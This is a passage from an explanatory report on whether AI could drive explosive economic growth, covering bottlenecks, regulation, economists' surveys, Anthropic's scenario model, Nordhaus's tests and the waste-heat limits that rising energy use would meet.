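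Besiroglu replied that people could do many slow things at the same time. Engineers could launch dozens of different rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it blow up and trying again a year later. They would learn more from better-designed experiments, and simulations might replace some tests. The apprentice robot is also a weaker example than it looks, because one trained robot could pass its skills to all the others. Clancy answered that nobody knows whether the savings on experiments would be large enough. Launching many rockets at once helps engineers compare designs, but it helps much less when each design depends on what they learned from the last explosion.

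Regulation could slow growth even if the technology worked perfectly. Governments could limit the training of large AI systems, or require human supervision in hospitals and courts. Clancy also listed existing requirements, including building permits, drug trials and professional licences.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect such limits to be only partly effective. AI would bring military power as well as wealth, so they compare it to nuclear weapons, which several countries acquired despite efforts to stop them. They also point out that from the 1780s to the 1840s England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers got both out. This shows that it is hard to keep a valuable technology from other countries. But England wasn't trying to stop its own factories from using the machines, so the example is weak evidence about whether a country could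 restrict AI at home.

Besiroglu also argues that the cost of training an AI system falls by about 60% a year. After ten years, training the same system would cost about a ten-thousandth as much, and hobbyists could train systems that only large companies can train now. This would make it very hard to police who trains AI, but a hospital still couldn't replace its doctors with AI if the law forbade it.

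The time it takes to build things could also limit growth, but it made little difference in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model. Because China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, they also think an economy where machines help with the building could reach 30%. However, China was copying factories and technologies that already existed elsewhere, and the world as a whole would have no more advanced economy to copy.

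### Demand for human service

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Computers play chess far better than people, but audiences still watch human champions. Clancy gives live concerts and classroom teaching as further examples, and suggests that people may insist on human judges and politicians.

Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5% to 10% of today's tasks fall into this group. They consider 0.7 a realistic elasticity for what people buy, which would let output grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold before human service held it back. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same formula gives 27-fold to 72-fold. That would still allow more than a decade of explosive growth, as long as displaced workers move into human-service jobs and machines take over the rest quickly.

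But the share might not stay so small. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn over $17 an hour plus tips. They earn that much because their customers can afford a human barista. If people spend more on human company as they get richer, today's spending will understate how much of the future economy needs people.

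### More workers or better institutions?

Hammond expects AI to speed up growth dramatically, but struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year for long. The simplest growth model produces an explosion only on a "knife edge", where a tiny change in one exponent turns endless growth into stagnation. This is one objection to forecasts of explosive growth, but it doesn't apply to models that include research, where growth accelerates across a wide range of values. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, doubling every machine and building has to raise output by at least 60%, rather than exactly 100%, for growth to accelerate.

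Hammond's point about institutions is stronger. Migrants from poor countries close at least 40% of the wage gap with native-born Americans as soon as they arrive in the United States. Their skills haven't changed, so much of the difference must come from the technology and institutions around them. If that is right, adding billions of machine workers could achieve much less than growth models predict. The same evidence can support the opposite view, though, because a machine worker could move immediately to the best-run firm in the richest country. But it couldn't create more such firms, and Hammond doubts that today's property rights and political systems would survive growth anywhere near 30%.

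In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that human thinking is only one part of how people make better tools. He borrows the example of Intel from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel has long used its newest chips to design the next ones, which is a form of self-improvement, but its growth slowed as it got bigger. Even a million times as many programmers would soon need more hardware and energy, so the whole economy would have to grow with them.

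Like the shortage of computing power in AI research, this is a bigger problem for software alone than for an economy that can build more chips. Vinding's evidence from computing is also out of date. He wrote that the rapid growth in computing power used for the largest AI training runs seemed to have stopped after 2018, but it later resumed.

Hammond and Vinding draw on the economist Robert Gordon, whose book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* argues that people have already made many of the most valuable inventions. Some improvements can happen only once. Literacy can't rise above 100%, and electric motors are already about 90% efficient. Gordon's argument is convincing about the long run, but many one-time improvements could arrive close together. A world that cured most diseases and automated most services within twenty years might grow extremely fast and then have little left to improve.

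### Measuring the bottleneck

Better estimates of σ would narrow the disagreement considerably. Erdil and Besiroglu treat a σ of one-third as pessimistic, but concede that it could plausibly block explosive growth if humans still did a quarter of tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their normal case.

The two pairs cite different studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Erdil and Besiroglu use a review with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti cite a review with a mean of 0.3 and two recent studies with results between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also argue that all such figures are too high for this purpose. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them and also give them new tasks, so capital seems to replace labour more easily than one task can replace another. This argument favours their lower value, though every estimate comes from economies that changed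 far less than the one both pairs are trying to predict.

Randomized trials could help show how well AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu, who found conflicting elasticities for AI research, plan to run them. For the wider economy, computers' share of income is a useful sign of how strong the bottlenecks are. It fell as chips became abundant, as expected if σ is below 1. If it rose for years while computing kept getting cheaper, that would probably mean either that the bottlenecks are weaker than Jones and Tonetti think or that machines are taking over new tasks much faster.

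Whether machines can do physical work may matter even more. Desk work makes up only about half of what Jones and Tonetti count as labour, so an AI confined to computers would leave people with most of the tasks that limit output. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour remains necessary even with unlimited computing power if machines can never do at least one essential physical task. But the model assumes that such a task exists, which may not be true. Jones and Tonetti's candidates include rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. A robot that could do both for less than a person's wage would remove two of the clearest examples of a weak link.

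## What do forecasts and economic data show so far?

The American economy has not sped up. It grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), compared with about 3% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* People who expect growth to rise tenfold have to rely on forecasts and small signs in the data, both of which are easy to misread.

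### Growth and productivity now

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose by 1.9% a year over the same five years, close to its postwar average of about 2%. So GDP growth has slowed mainly because the workforce is growing more slowly. TFP, the better measure of technology, rose by about 1% a year.

Official forecasters expect economic growth to stay near its recent pace. Karger and colleagues collected nine other growth projections for 2025 to 2029, including those of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office and the International Monetary Fund. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1% a year, and the White House budget office expects 2.8%. Only two extend to the late 2040s, with growth of 1.3% and 1.6%.

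These figures are for the United States, while Hanson and Bostrom wrote about the world economy. But the United States is a sensible place to look first, because much of the spending on AI happens there and it can't grow quickly by copying a more advanced economy, as China did.

That spending makes GDP harder to interpret. GDP includes a new data centre in the year it is built, even if nobody ever finds a use for its computers. Five American technology companies made capital investments of $448 billion in 2025, according to an Epoch AI figure that Karger and colleagues cite. That is about 1.5% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, though some of the money was spent abroad or on things unrelated to AI.

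This spending adds to growth only when it increases. If it rose by half in one year, it would add about 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth, minus whatever the companies spent on imported chips. If it then stayed at the new level, it would add nothing the following year. A productivity gain lasts longer, because the same people and machines keep producing more. So a building boom could raise growth for a few years even if AI made no one more productive.

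### What economists and AI experts expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked four groups about American economic growth: 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours to answer on average.

The survey described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by the end of 2030:

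- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

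An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth. The brackets give the median low and high estimates where the paper reports them. Respondents gave growth a 10% chance of falling below their low estimate and a 10% chance of exceeding their high estimate.

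| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | If rapid, 2025–29 | If rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

No group forecasts growth near 30%, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks. The columns for the late 2040s matter more, since AI that arrives in 2030 can hardly affect growth in 2027.

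The economists' forecasts imply that rapid progress would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. In the weak-links model, the economy would become at least five times larger if machines could do unlimited amounts of 80% of tasks and workers moved to the other tasks. So the economists must expect either much stronger bottlenecks or very slow adoption. In their written explanations, they mention adoption most often, and point out that electricity and personal computers took decades to measurably raise productivity. They also mention an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

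These medians call for some caution. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have pulled the answers towards those rates. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel winners and other well-known economists that the researchers had invited. The medians also hide some extreme views, including those of a few experts who forecast growth well above 10%.

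Karger and colleagues also found that the economists they surveyed disagreed more about the effects of a given level of AI than about how likely that level was. The first disagreement accounted for 16% of the variation in their growth forecasts for 2030, and the second for only 0.3%. Most of the variation came from each person's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued instead that people differ mainly over how good AI will get, and agree on what very good AI would do to the economy.

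That comparison is less decisive than it looks. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so the only disagreement about AI ability it measures is how likely the rapid scenario is. If two people both expect rapid progress but have very different machines in mind, the method counts that difference as a disagreement about economics.

### From tasks to growth

Another way to forecast is to add up the tasks AI might do and the savings on each. The economist Daron Acemoglu took this approach in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He used Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in productivity is roughly the share of spending on the affected tasks multiplied by the average saving on them. According to MIT Sloan, he estimated that AI could profitably do only about 5% of tasks within ten years. He calculated that TFP would rise by no more than 0.66% over the decade, and thought even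 that might be too high.

In September 2026, economists at the AI company Anthropic and their co-authors used the same arithmetic with a much wider range of assumptions. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030. To a first approximation, the gain in TFP is

gain = 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of tasks AI can help with, d is the fraction of that work people actually use AI for, and a is the logarithm of the productivity gain each time they use it.

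| | Acemoglu, over ten years | Modest, by 2030 | Substantial, by 2030 | Extreme, by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with (m) | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work uses it (d) | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI (m × d) | about 5% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
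| Total gain in TFP | at most 0.66% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Total gain in GDP | 1.1–1.6% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Acemoglu's estimate for ten years nearly matches the modest scenario's for less than four. The extreme scenario has 2.5 times as many suitable tasks as the modest one, three times as much use and a gain per task (in logarithms) 2.7 times as large. Multiplied together, these differences make the productivity gain 20 times as large.

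The share of work AI does alone barely affects TFP, because a task gets cheaper by the same amount whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. But when AI replaces workers, firms need more machines, and the extra investment raises output further. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than without AI, and this extra capital accounts for more than half of the GDP gain. If investors supplied capital less readily, the gain could be as low as 21%.

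In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, American GDP would reach $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, with the economy doubling every 4.5 years. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) notes that this growth rate is more than seven times the present one. It is still only half the threshold for explosive growth. AI could not sustain it indefinitely, because the model includes no advances in robotics and about 38% of work stays with people however good AI becomes.

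The scenario is not a forecast. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to any of the three scenarios, and some economists who read a draft thought the extreme one should be called a thought experiment. Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits when people believe AI will transform the economy. However, the extreme scenario includes 12% unemployment, which is bad publicity for AI.

Some reviewers thought the model was too cautious about research. The model has no feedback from new ideas to better AI, so it can't produce the runaway growth found in models where research automates itself. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Any effect of AI improving itself has to be included in the assumed gains on each task.

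Growth in the three scenarios averages about 2.3%, 3.6% and 7.6% a year over 2025 to 2029. In the survey, the economists' forecast of 3.3% under rapid progress is close to the substantial scenario's 3.6%. The extreme scenario's 7.6% is higher than even the AI experts' high estimate of 6.5% for those years.

People's answers also seem to depend on what they are asked. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They put the answers into their model and got median growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, and the answer was 2.4% a year for 2025 to 2029. The gap is large, though the two figures cover different periods. Either people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or they expect obstacles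 that the model leaves out.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of accelerating growth in existing data. He built a growth model in which the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace ordinary inputs such as labour.

Suppose computers become 10% more effective every year, the number of workers stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on computers as computers get cheaper. In this reversal of Baumol's cost disease, more and more of the economy improves at 10% a year, and growth accelerates even though inventors work no faster.

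If an economy were on this path, several trends should already be visible. In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counts six predictions and reports that the data contradicted four of them. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* explains several of the tests:

| Prediction | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Prices of investment goods fall ever faster relative to wages | No |
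| The stock of capital rises quickly relative to output | No |
| A larger share of income goes to capital | Yes, but slowly |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100. The journal version of the study (Nordhaus 2021) also predates the spread of today's AI. More recent figures don't change his conclusion, since labour productivity is growing at about its postwar average.

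Nordhaus's tests are good at detecting gradual change, in which computers replace a little more labour every year. They would be much worse at detecting the change in Hanson's basic model, where growth jumps only once machine workers become cheaper than people. Even a year before the jump, the tests would show no acceleration.

### Forecasts by named people

Individual forecasters disagree far more than the survey's medians suggest. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several growth scenarios. The highest is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, and "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Acemoglu's is among the lowest.

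Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly expects the economy to grow about 5% a year until a hostile superintelligence kills everyone within seconds. On that view, growth would never become explosive while people were alive to measure it, and economic data would not show that the catastrophe was coming.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fall in between, giving roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

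These are personal judgements, and few of the people who made them have a track record. The superforecasters have one, but mostly on questions about world events over much shorter periods, and nobody has shown that this skill carries over to predicting growth in the 2040s. Such forecasts can be badly wrong, as Hanson's was when he gave 2025 as his median date for the start of very fast growth.

### What would count as an early sign?

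Slow growth now can't refute a claim about machines that do nearly all work, because no such machines exist yet. In the weak-links model, growth stays ordinary for most of the transition to such machines. Today's growth rate is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. By their formula, this would have raised American productivity by less than 0.4% so far. An effect that small is nearly impossible to detect in economic data, and it is consistent with AI having either modest or extreme effects later.

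If we extend their adoption curves, the scenarios diverge quite soon. By mid-2027, AI would be involved in about 1.9% of all work in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. A tripling of AI's share of work in a year would therefore be a serious sign of the extreme scenario, while a rise of a third would suggest the modest one.

Productivity would respond later and less clearly. Over the same twelve months, AI would add about 0.1 percentage points to TFP growth in the modest scenario, 0.3 in the substantial one and 1.1 in the extreme one, which would roughly double the normal rate. But TFP can easily move by a point in a single year for other reasons, so it would take several good years in a row to be convincing. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anton Korinek says the next year or two should show how fast AI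 is improving and spreading. Axios adds that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signals.

The share of income that goes to workers is another useful measure. In the substantial scenario it falls from 60% to 56% by 2030, almost as much as it fell in the United States in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario it falls to 45%. A drop of several points within a few years would suggest that machines were replacing workers on a large scale, especially if productivity was also rising.

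Employment figures are harder to interpret. One American study found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but the decline was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI. Karger and colleagues cite both studies and conclude that AI's effect on the economy as a whole is still difficult to isolate.

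The most important signs of explosive growth would come from physical work, where most of the bottlenecks are. Cheap robots that could do ordinary construction and care work would be stronger evidence than another advance in software. Record spending on data centres would be much weaker evidence, because it shows only what investors expect.

Evidence against the claim will take longer. If AI reached the survey's rapid scenario by 2030 but growth was still below 4% in the late 2040s, the economists would have been right about bottlenecks and slow adoption. It would be very hard to argue that cheap machine labour leads quickly to explosive growth.

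## How soon would energy use and waste heat stop fast growth?

An economy that kept building robots would need more and more energy, nearly all of which would end up as heat. People now use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. The heat would become a serious problem in a century or two if that rate grew by 3% a year, and within months if it grew as fast as output does in Hanson's scenarios.

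### Why energy use ends as heat

Almost all the energy we use ends up as heat. A car engine loses most of its fuel's energy as heat straight away, and the brakes, tyres and air resistance eventually turn the rest into heat. A computer turns almost all its electricity into heat as it runs. A little energy stays locked up in things like refined aluminium, and some escapes into space as light and radio waves, but these exceptions are small. Balbi and Lingam (2025) therefore count all energy use as heat in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, their study of how long a technological civilization could last on an Earth-like planet.

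The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space. Hotter objects radiate more, so when people release extra heat, the Earth warms until it radiates that much more.

Fusion power would emit no carbon dioxide, but it would still add heat to the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms in the sea. Solar power beamed down from orbit would also add heat, because panels in space catch sunlight that would have missed the Earth.

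Solar panels on the ground add less heat, since most of the sunlight they catch would have heated the Earth anyway. They add heat only by being darker than whatever they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's calculation, perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels would add 0.3 units of heat for every unit of energy they collect, because the Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight. Black panels that turn only a fifth of the light into electricity could add as much as 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, though less over dark ground or sea. Only about half the sunlight arriving at the Earth reaches the surface, so panels with that efficiency would have to cover more than a third of all land to supply 2,000 TW.

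### A timetable for the heat

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, which is an average of 20 TW. The Earth intercepts about 173,000 TW of sunlight and reflects 30% of it, so it absorbs about 121,000 TW. People therefore use about one six-thousandth as much energy as the planet absorbs from the Sun.

Humanity's energy use of 20 TW, spread over the Earth's whole surface, is 0.04 watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre of sunlight, and greenhouse gases from human activity add a warming effect of about 2.7. So waste heat adds little warming today outside large cities.

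Balbi and Lingam's formula for the eventual warming, with the Earth's numbers put in, is

warming = 288 × [(1 + q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here q is the waste heat in watts per square metre and 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins (15°C). The power of 1/4 appears because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature.

The table assumes that energy use rises in step with output, starting from today's level.

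| Energy use | Heat per square metre | Eventual warming | At 3% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's (2,000 TW) | 4 W | 1.2°C | 156 years | 18 years | 13 weeks |
| 500 times (10,000 TW) | 20 W | 6°C | 210 years | 24 years | 18 weeks |
| 4,400 times (88,000 TW) | 170 W | 42°C | 284 years | 32 years | 24 weeks |
| 6,000 times (about as much as absorbed sunlight) | 240 W | 54°C | 294 years | 33 years | 25 weeks |

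The warming figures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out knock-on effects such as extra water vapour in the air. Balbi and Lingam compared it with a climate model's results for waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming and the model gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The gap could be larger for a hundredfold rise in energy use. That rise would add about 4 watts per square metre, about the same as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists usually expect to cause about 3°C of warming in the long run. It would therefore cause roughly 1 to 3°C of warming, on top of whatever greenhouse gases had already caused.

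According to the physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, energy use has grown more slowly than gross world product, at about 2% a year rather than 3%, because the energy needed per unit of output falls by about 1% a year. If energy use kept growing two-thirds as fast as output, every time in the table would be 50% longer. The hundredfold rise in energy use would take 26 years at 30% annual growth and 20 weeks if output doubled every two weeks.

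*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Its physical output could double about once a year, or about every two years if it stopped burning fossil fuels. Most of that output would be machinery, materials, energy and factories, and making twice as much by the same methods takes about twice the energy. Energy use would therefore rise a hundredfold in 7 to 13 years. Binder concludes that a shortage of natural resources wouldn't by itself stop this growth, but his analysis covers minerals, fuels and the climate effects of burning them, and leaves out waste heat.

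Energy use and waste heat would become a problem much sooner in Hanson's 2008 scenario. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that once the economy was doubling every year, it might grow a million-fold within two more years. If energy use rose in proportion, people would release about 165 times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Limiting the rise in energy use to a hundredfold would require a 10,000-fold cut in the energy needed per unit of output, which would take more than 900 years at the historical rate of 1% a year. Even if efficiency improved faster as the economy grew faster, so that energy use grew at two-thirds the rate of output, it would reach 200,000 TW. Growth on Hanson's scale would therefore require an enormous improvement in efficiency, an economy that has mostly left the Earth, or growth in value that uses hardly any more energy.

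### How strong are the published limits?

Balbi and Lingam calculate that a civilization whose energy use grows by about 1% a year would make its planet uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years. One of their two danger levels is 6°C of rapid warming, which some ecological models suggest could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. The other is around 42°C of warming, when enough water vapour could reach the upper atmosphere for the planet to start losing its oceans to space.

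They count from the start of exponential growth, which for people was around 1800. If energy use instead grew 1% a year from today's level, it would take about 620 years to cause 6°C of warming and 840 years to cause 42°C.

The physics behind these estimates is solid, and the dates hardly depend on the details. If the model overstated the heat from each unit of energy by a factor of two, the limit would arrive one doubling later, which is 70 years at 1% growth and less than three years at 30%. The assumption that energy use will keep growing exponentially is weaker. Murphy points out that growth in energy use has been slowing for fifty years. He calculates that growth of 2.3% a year would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, to show that extending the trend is absurd. He expects energy use to stop growing long before then.

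Nachtrieb and Smith apply the same reasoning to AI. They calculate when energy use would reach five limits if it grew at various continuous rates. The table shows their rounded results for 3% and 15% growth.

| Limit | At 3% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all the sunlight arriving at the Earth | 300 years | 60 years |
| Waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 100°C | 330 years | 67 years |
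| Fusion uses up the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans | 680 years | 150 years |
| Energy use equals the Sun's entire output | 1,020 years | 200 years |
| Expansion at the speed of light can't reach new stars fast enough | 1,340 years | 240 years |

The oceans hold enough deuterium to supply today's energy use for about 25 billion years. If energy use grew 15% a year, the deuterium would last only 150 years, and waste heat would have boiled the oceans by then.

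But the 67-year figure is misleading as a forecast about AI, because Nachtrieb and Smith take the recent growth in data centres' electricity use, about 15% a year, and apply it to all the energy people use. By their figures, AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, which is about a quarter of one percent of all energy. Starting from that share adds about 40 years to the timetable. They expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, but at their growth rates this would happen in the mid-2050s or later.

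Using 100°C as the limit, however, overestimates the time available. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, points out that people would die before the surface reached that temperature. If all energy use grew by 15% a year, Balbi and Lingam's 6°C level would arrive after about 41 years. Starting from AI's actual share of energy use, it would take about 80 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith list things that could slow AI's growth, including expensive electricity, better chips and a shortage of training data. They also call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if energy demand keeps growing. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from moving industry into space, though this doesn't affect the equations.

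In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) warn that the world has only 6.5 years before it passes a critical threshold. They propose adding AI's heat as a tenth "planetary boundary" to the existing list of nine environmental limits, which includes climate change and biodiversity loss. They would measure it as the new heat from AI minus any heat that AI saves by making the rest of the economy more efficient.

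The countdown is based on estimates that the world is 0.3°C below 1.5°C of warming and that it takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules to warm the climate system by one degree. Another 1.42 × 10²³ joules would therefore bring warming to 1.5°C. The Earth is gaining 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, and at that rate it would reach 1.5°C in 6.5 years.

Almost none of that heat comes from AI. The Earth is gaining heat mainly because greenhouse gases trap it. All human energy use releases only about 3% as much heat as the planet is gaining, and data centres release roughly a ten-thousandth as much. Zhu and Zhu accept that AI's heat is a minor factor today, but suggest that uncontrolled AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat to shorten it to five years, AI would have to use an average of about 200 TW over that time, ten times the power people now use for everything.

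The proposal makes more sense as a plan for the next century. Even then, a limit on all waste heat would be easier to defend than one on AI alone, since a joule from a steelworks warms the planet as much as a joule from a data centre.

### Could a burst of growth finish before the heat mattered?

A limit on the economy's size doesn't limit how fast it can grow before reaching it. If energy use kept pace with ten years of 30% annual growth, it would reach about 280 TW, and the waste heat would cause less than 0.2°C of warming by the formula, so it wouldn't prevent a decade of explosive growth. If the extra energy came from coal and gas, their carbon dioxide would be a far bigger problem.

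This reply works less well for Hanson's faster scenarios. If his em economy doubled every month for a year, energy use would rise about 4,100-fold, close to the level that would eventually cause 42°C of warming. Two years of such growth would raise it 17 million-fold. So heat is a serious objection to the longest and fastest bursts, but a weak one to growth at ten times today's rate.

The oceans would delay the warming. Zhu and Zhu's estimate of the climate's heat capacity implies that 2,000 TW of waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.13°C in the first year, while 120,000 TW would warm it by about 8°C. An economy doubling every two weeks could exceed a safe level of energy use before anyone measured much warming, and would then have to cut back very quickly.

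### How much time would efficiency buy?

If every use of energy became ten times more efficient, the economy could grow ten times larger before reaching the same heat limit. That would postpone the limit by 78 years at 3% growth, 9 years at 30%, and less than 7 weeks if the economy doubled every two weeks, as in Hanson's scenario.

Computers have the most room to improve. Zhu and Zhu note that today's best chips typically give off about 100,000 times as much heat as the theoretical minimum for erasing information. If everything became 100,000 times more efficient, an economy that doubled every two weeks could keep growing that fast for another 33 weeks.

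Physical machines have far less room to become more efficient. Electric motors are already close to their limit, and Murphy says that LED lamps could improve by a factor of only about three. These uses would soon account for most energy use. Even if computing took 99% of all energy and then came to need none, total energy use would fall only 100-fold, because the other 1% would remain. The uses that can improve least would limit the total savings, much as weak links limit automation.

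Efficiency can also encourage people to use more. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, by the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath, argues that real computers can't reach the theoretical minimum and that cheaper computing will increase computing so much that energy use rises anyway. Both points are plausible, and cheap machine labour would give people many new uses for computers. But he also concludes that heat rules out explosive growth altogether, and he gives no numbers to show that the limit is close enough to do that. The hundredfold rise in the timetable allows almost eighteen years of growth at 30%, even with no improvement in efficiency.

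People could also offset some waste heat by blocking sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space. Offsetting 2,000 TW would require blocking about 1.7% of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs, which is at least conceivable, but at 120,000 TW they would have to block nearly all of it, leaving almost no light for crops or solar panels.

### Moving industry off the Earth

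Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for a civilization whose energy use is growing: it destroys itself, it stops increasing its energy use, or it moves the increase into space. Computing is the easiest activity to move, because data can travel to and from orbit by radio or laser. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has already applied to launch a constellation of AI data centres.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) explain in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that data centres in orbit would be hard to cool. The vacuum would insulate them, so they could lose heat only by radiating it, from fins covering several square kilometres. Zhu and Zhu still called moving computing off the Earth the obvious long-term solution. In Part II they decided that poor cooling and launch costs ruled it out on any useful scale, but they gave no new figures to support the change of view.

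Cooling data centres in space looks like the smaller problem. At about room temperature, a flat radiator radiating from both sides needs roughly one square kilometre per gigawatt. Solar panels for the same gigawatt would cover about three square kilometres, so anyone who could build the panels could probably build the radiator too. Launches may be a bigger problem, because rockets release heat into the atmosphere. Each data centre has to run in space long enough to keep more heat out of the atmosphere than its launch added.

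Heavy industry would be much harder to move. Factories in space would have to get metals from the Moon or asteroids, or by rocket from Earth. Homes, food and transport for people on Earth would still produce heat here. An economy growing at 3% a year would have a century or two to build industry in space, and one growing at 30% would have about two decades. An economy doubling every two weeks would have 13 to 18 weeks, which is less time than a spacecraft usually takes to reach Mars.

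Growth at that pace would also soon reach energy limits in space. Energy use would equal the Sun's entire output after about 1,030 years at 3% growth, 117 years at 30%, or 88 weeks if it doubled every two weeks. The nearest other star is more than four light-years away, so the fastest-growing economy would be using all of the Sun's output years before it could reach another star.

### Hanson's own argument about limits

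Hanson agrees that growth must end. He argued in a 2009 blog post, *Limits to growth*, that today's growth rates couldn't continue for another ten thousand years. Vinding (2017) quotes the calculation in *The future of growth*. If the economy doubles every 15 years for ten thousand years, it grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. Our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy vastly larger than today's world economy. Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar result in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, after 8,200 years of growth at 2%. Some of his readers replied that creativity could keep making life better without using more materials, which raises the question of what economic value consists of.

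Hanson's speculation about an economy that doubles every few days is consistent with his pessimism about the distant future, though a writer at Econlib (2009) found the combination strange. The number of atoms limits how many times the economy can double, and a faster economy reaches that limit sooner. As Vinding points out, Hanson's fast growth mode would use up ten thousand years' worth of ordinary growth in less than a century. At a doubling time of 15 days, it would take about 27 years.

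Hanson's argument is therefore strong evidence against endless growth but almost no evidence against a brief period of very fast growth. Giving every atom in the galaxy an economy the size of today's would take about 232 doublings. That is about 3,500 years at Hanson's 15-year doubling time, or about nine years if the economy doubled every two weeks. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so even at the speed of light, an economy could not reach most of it in nine years.

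## Can output grow without using up materials and damaging ecosystems?

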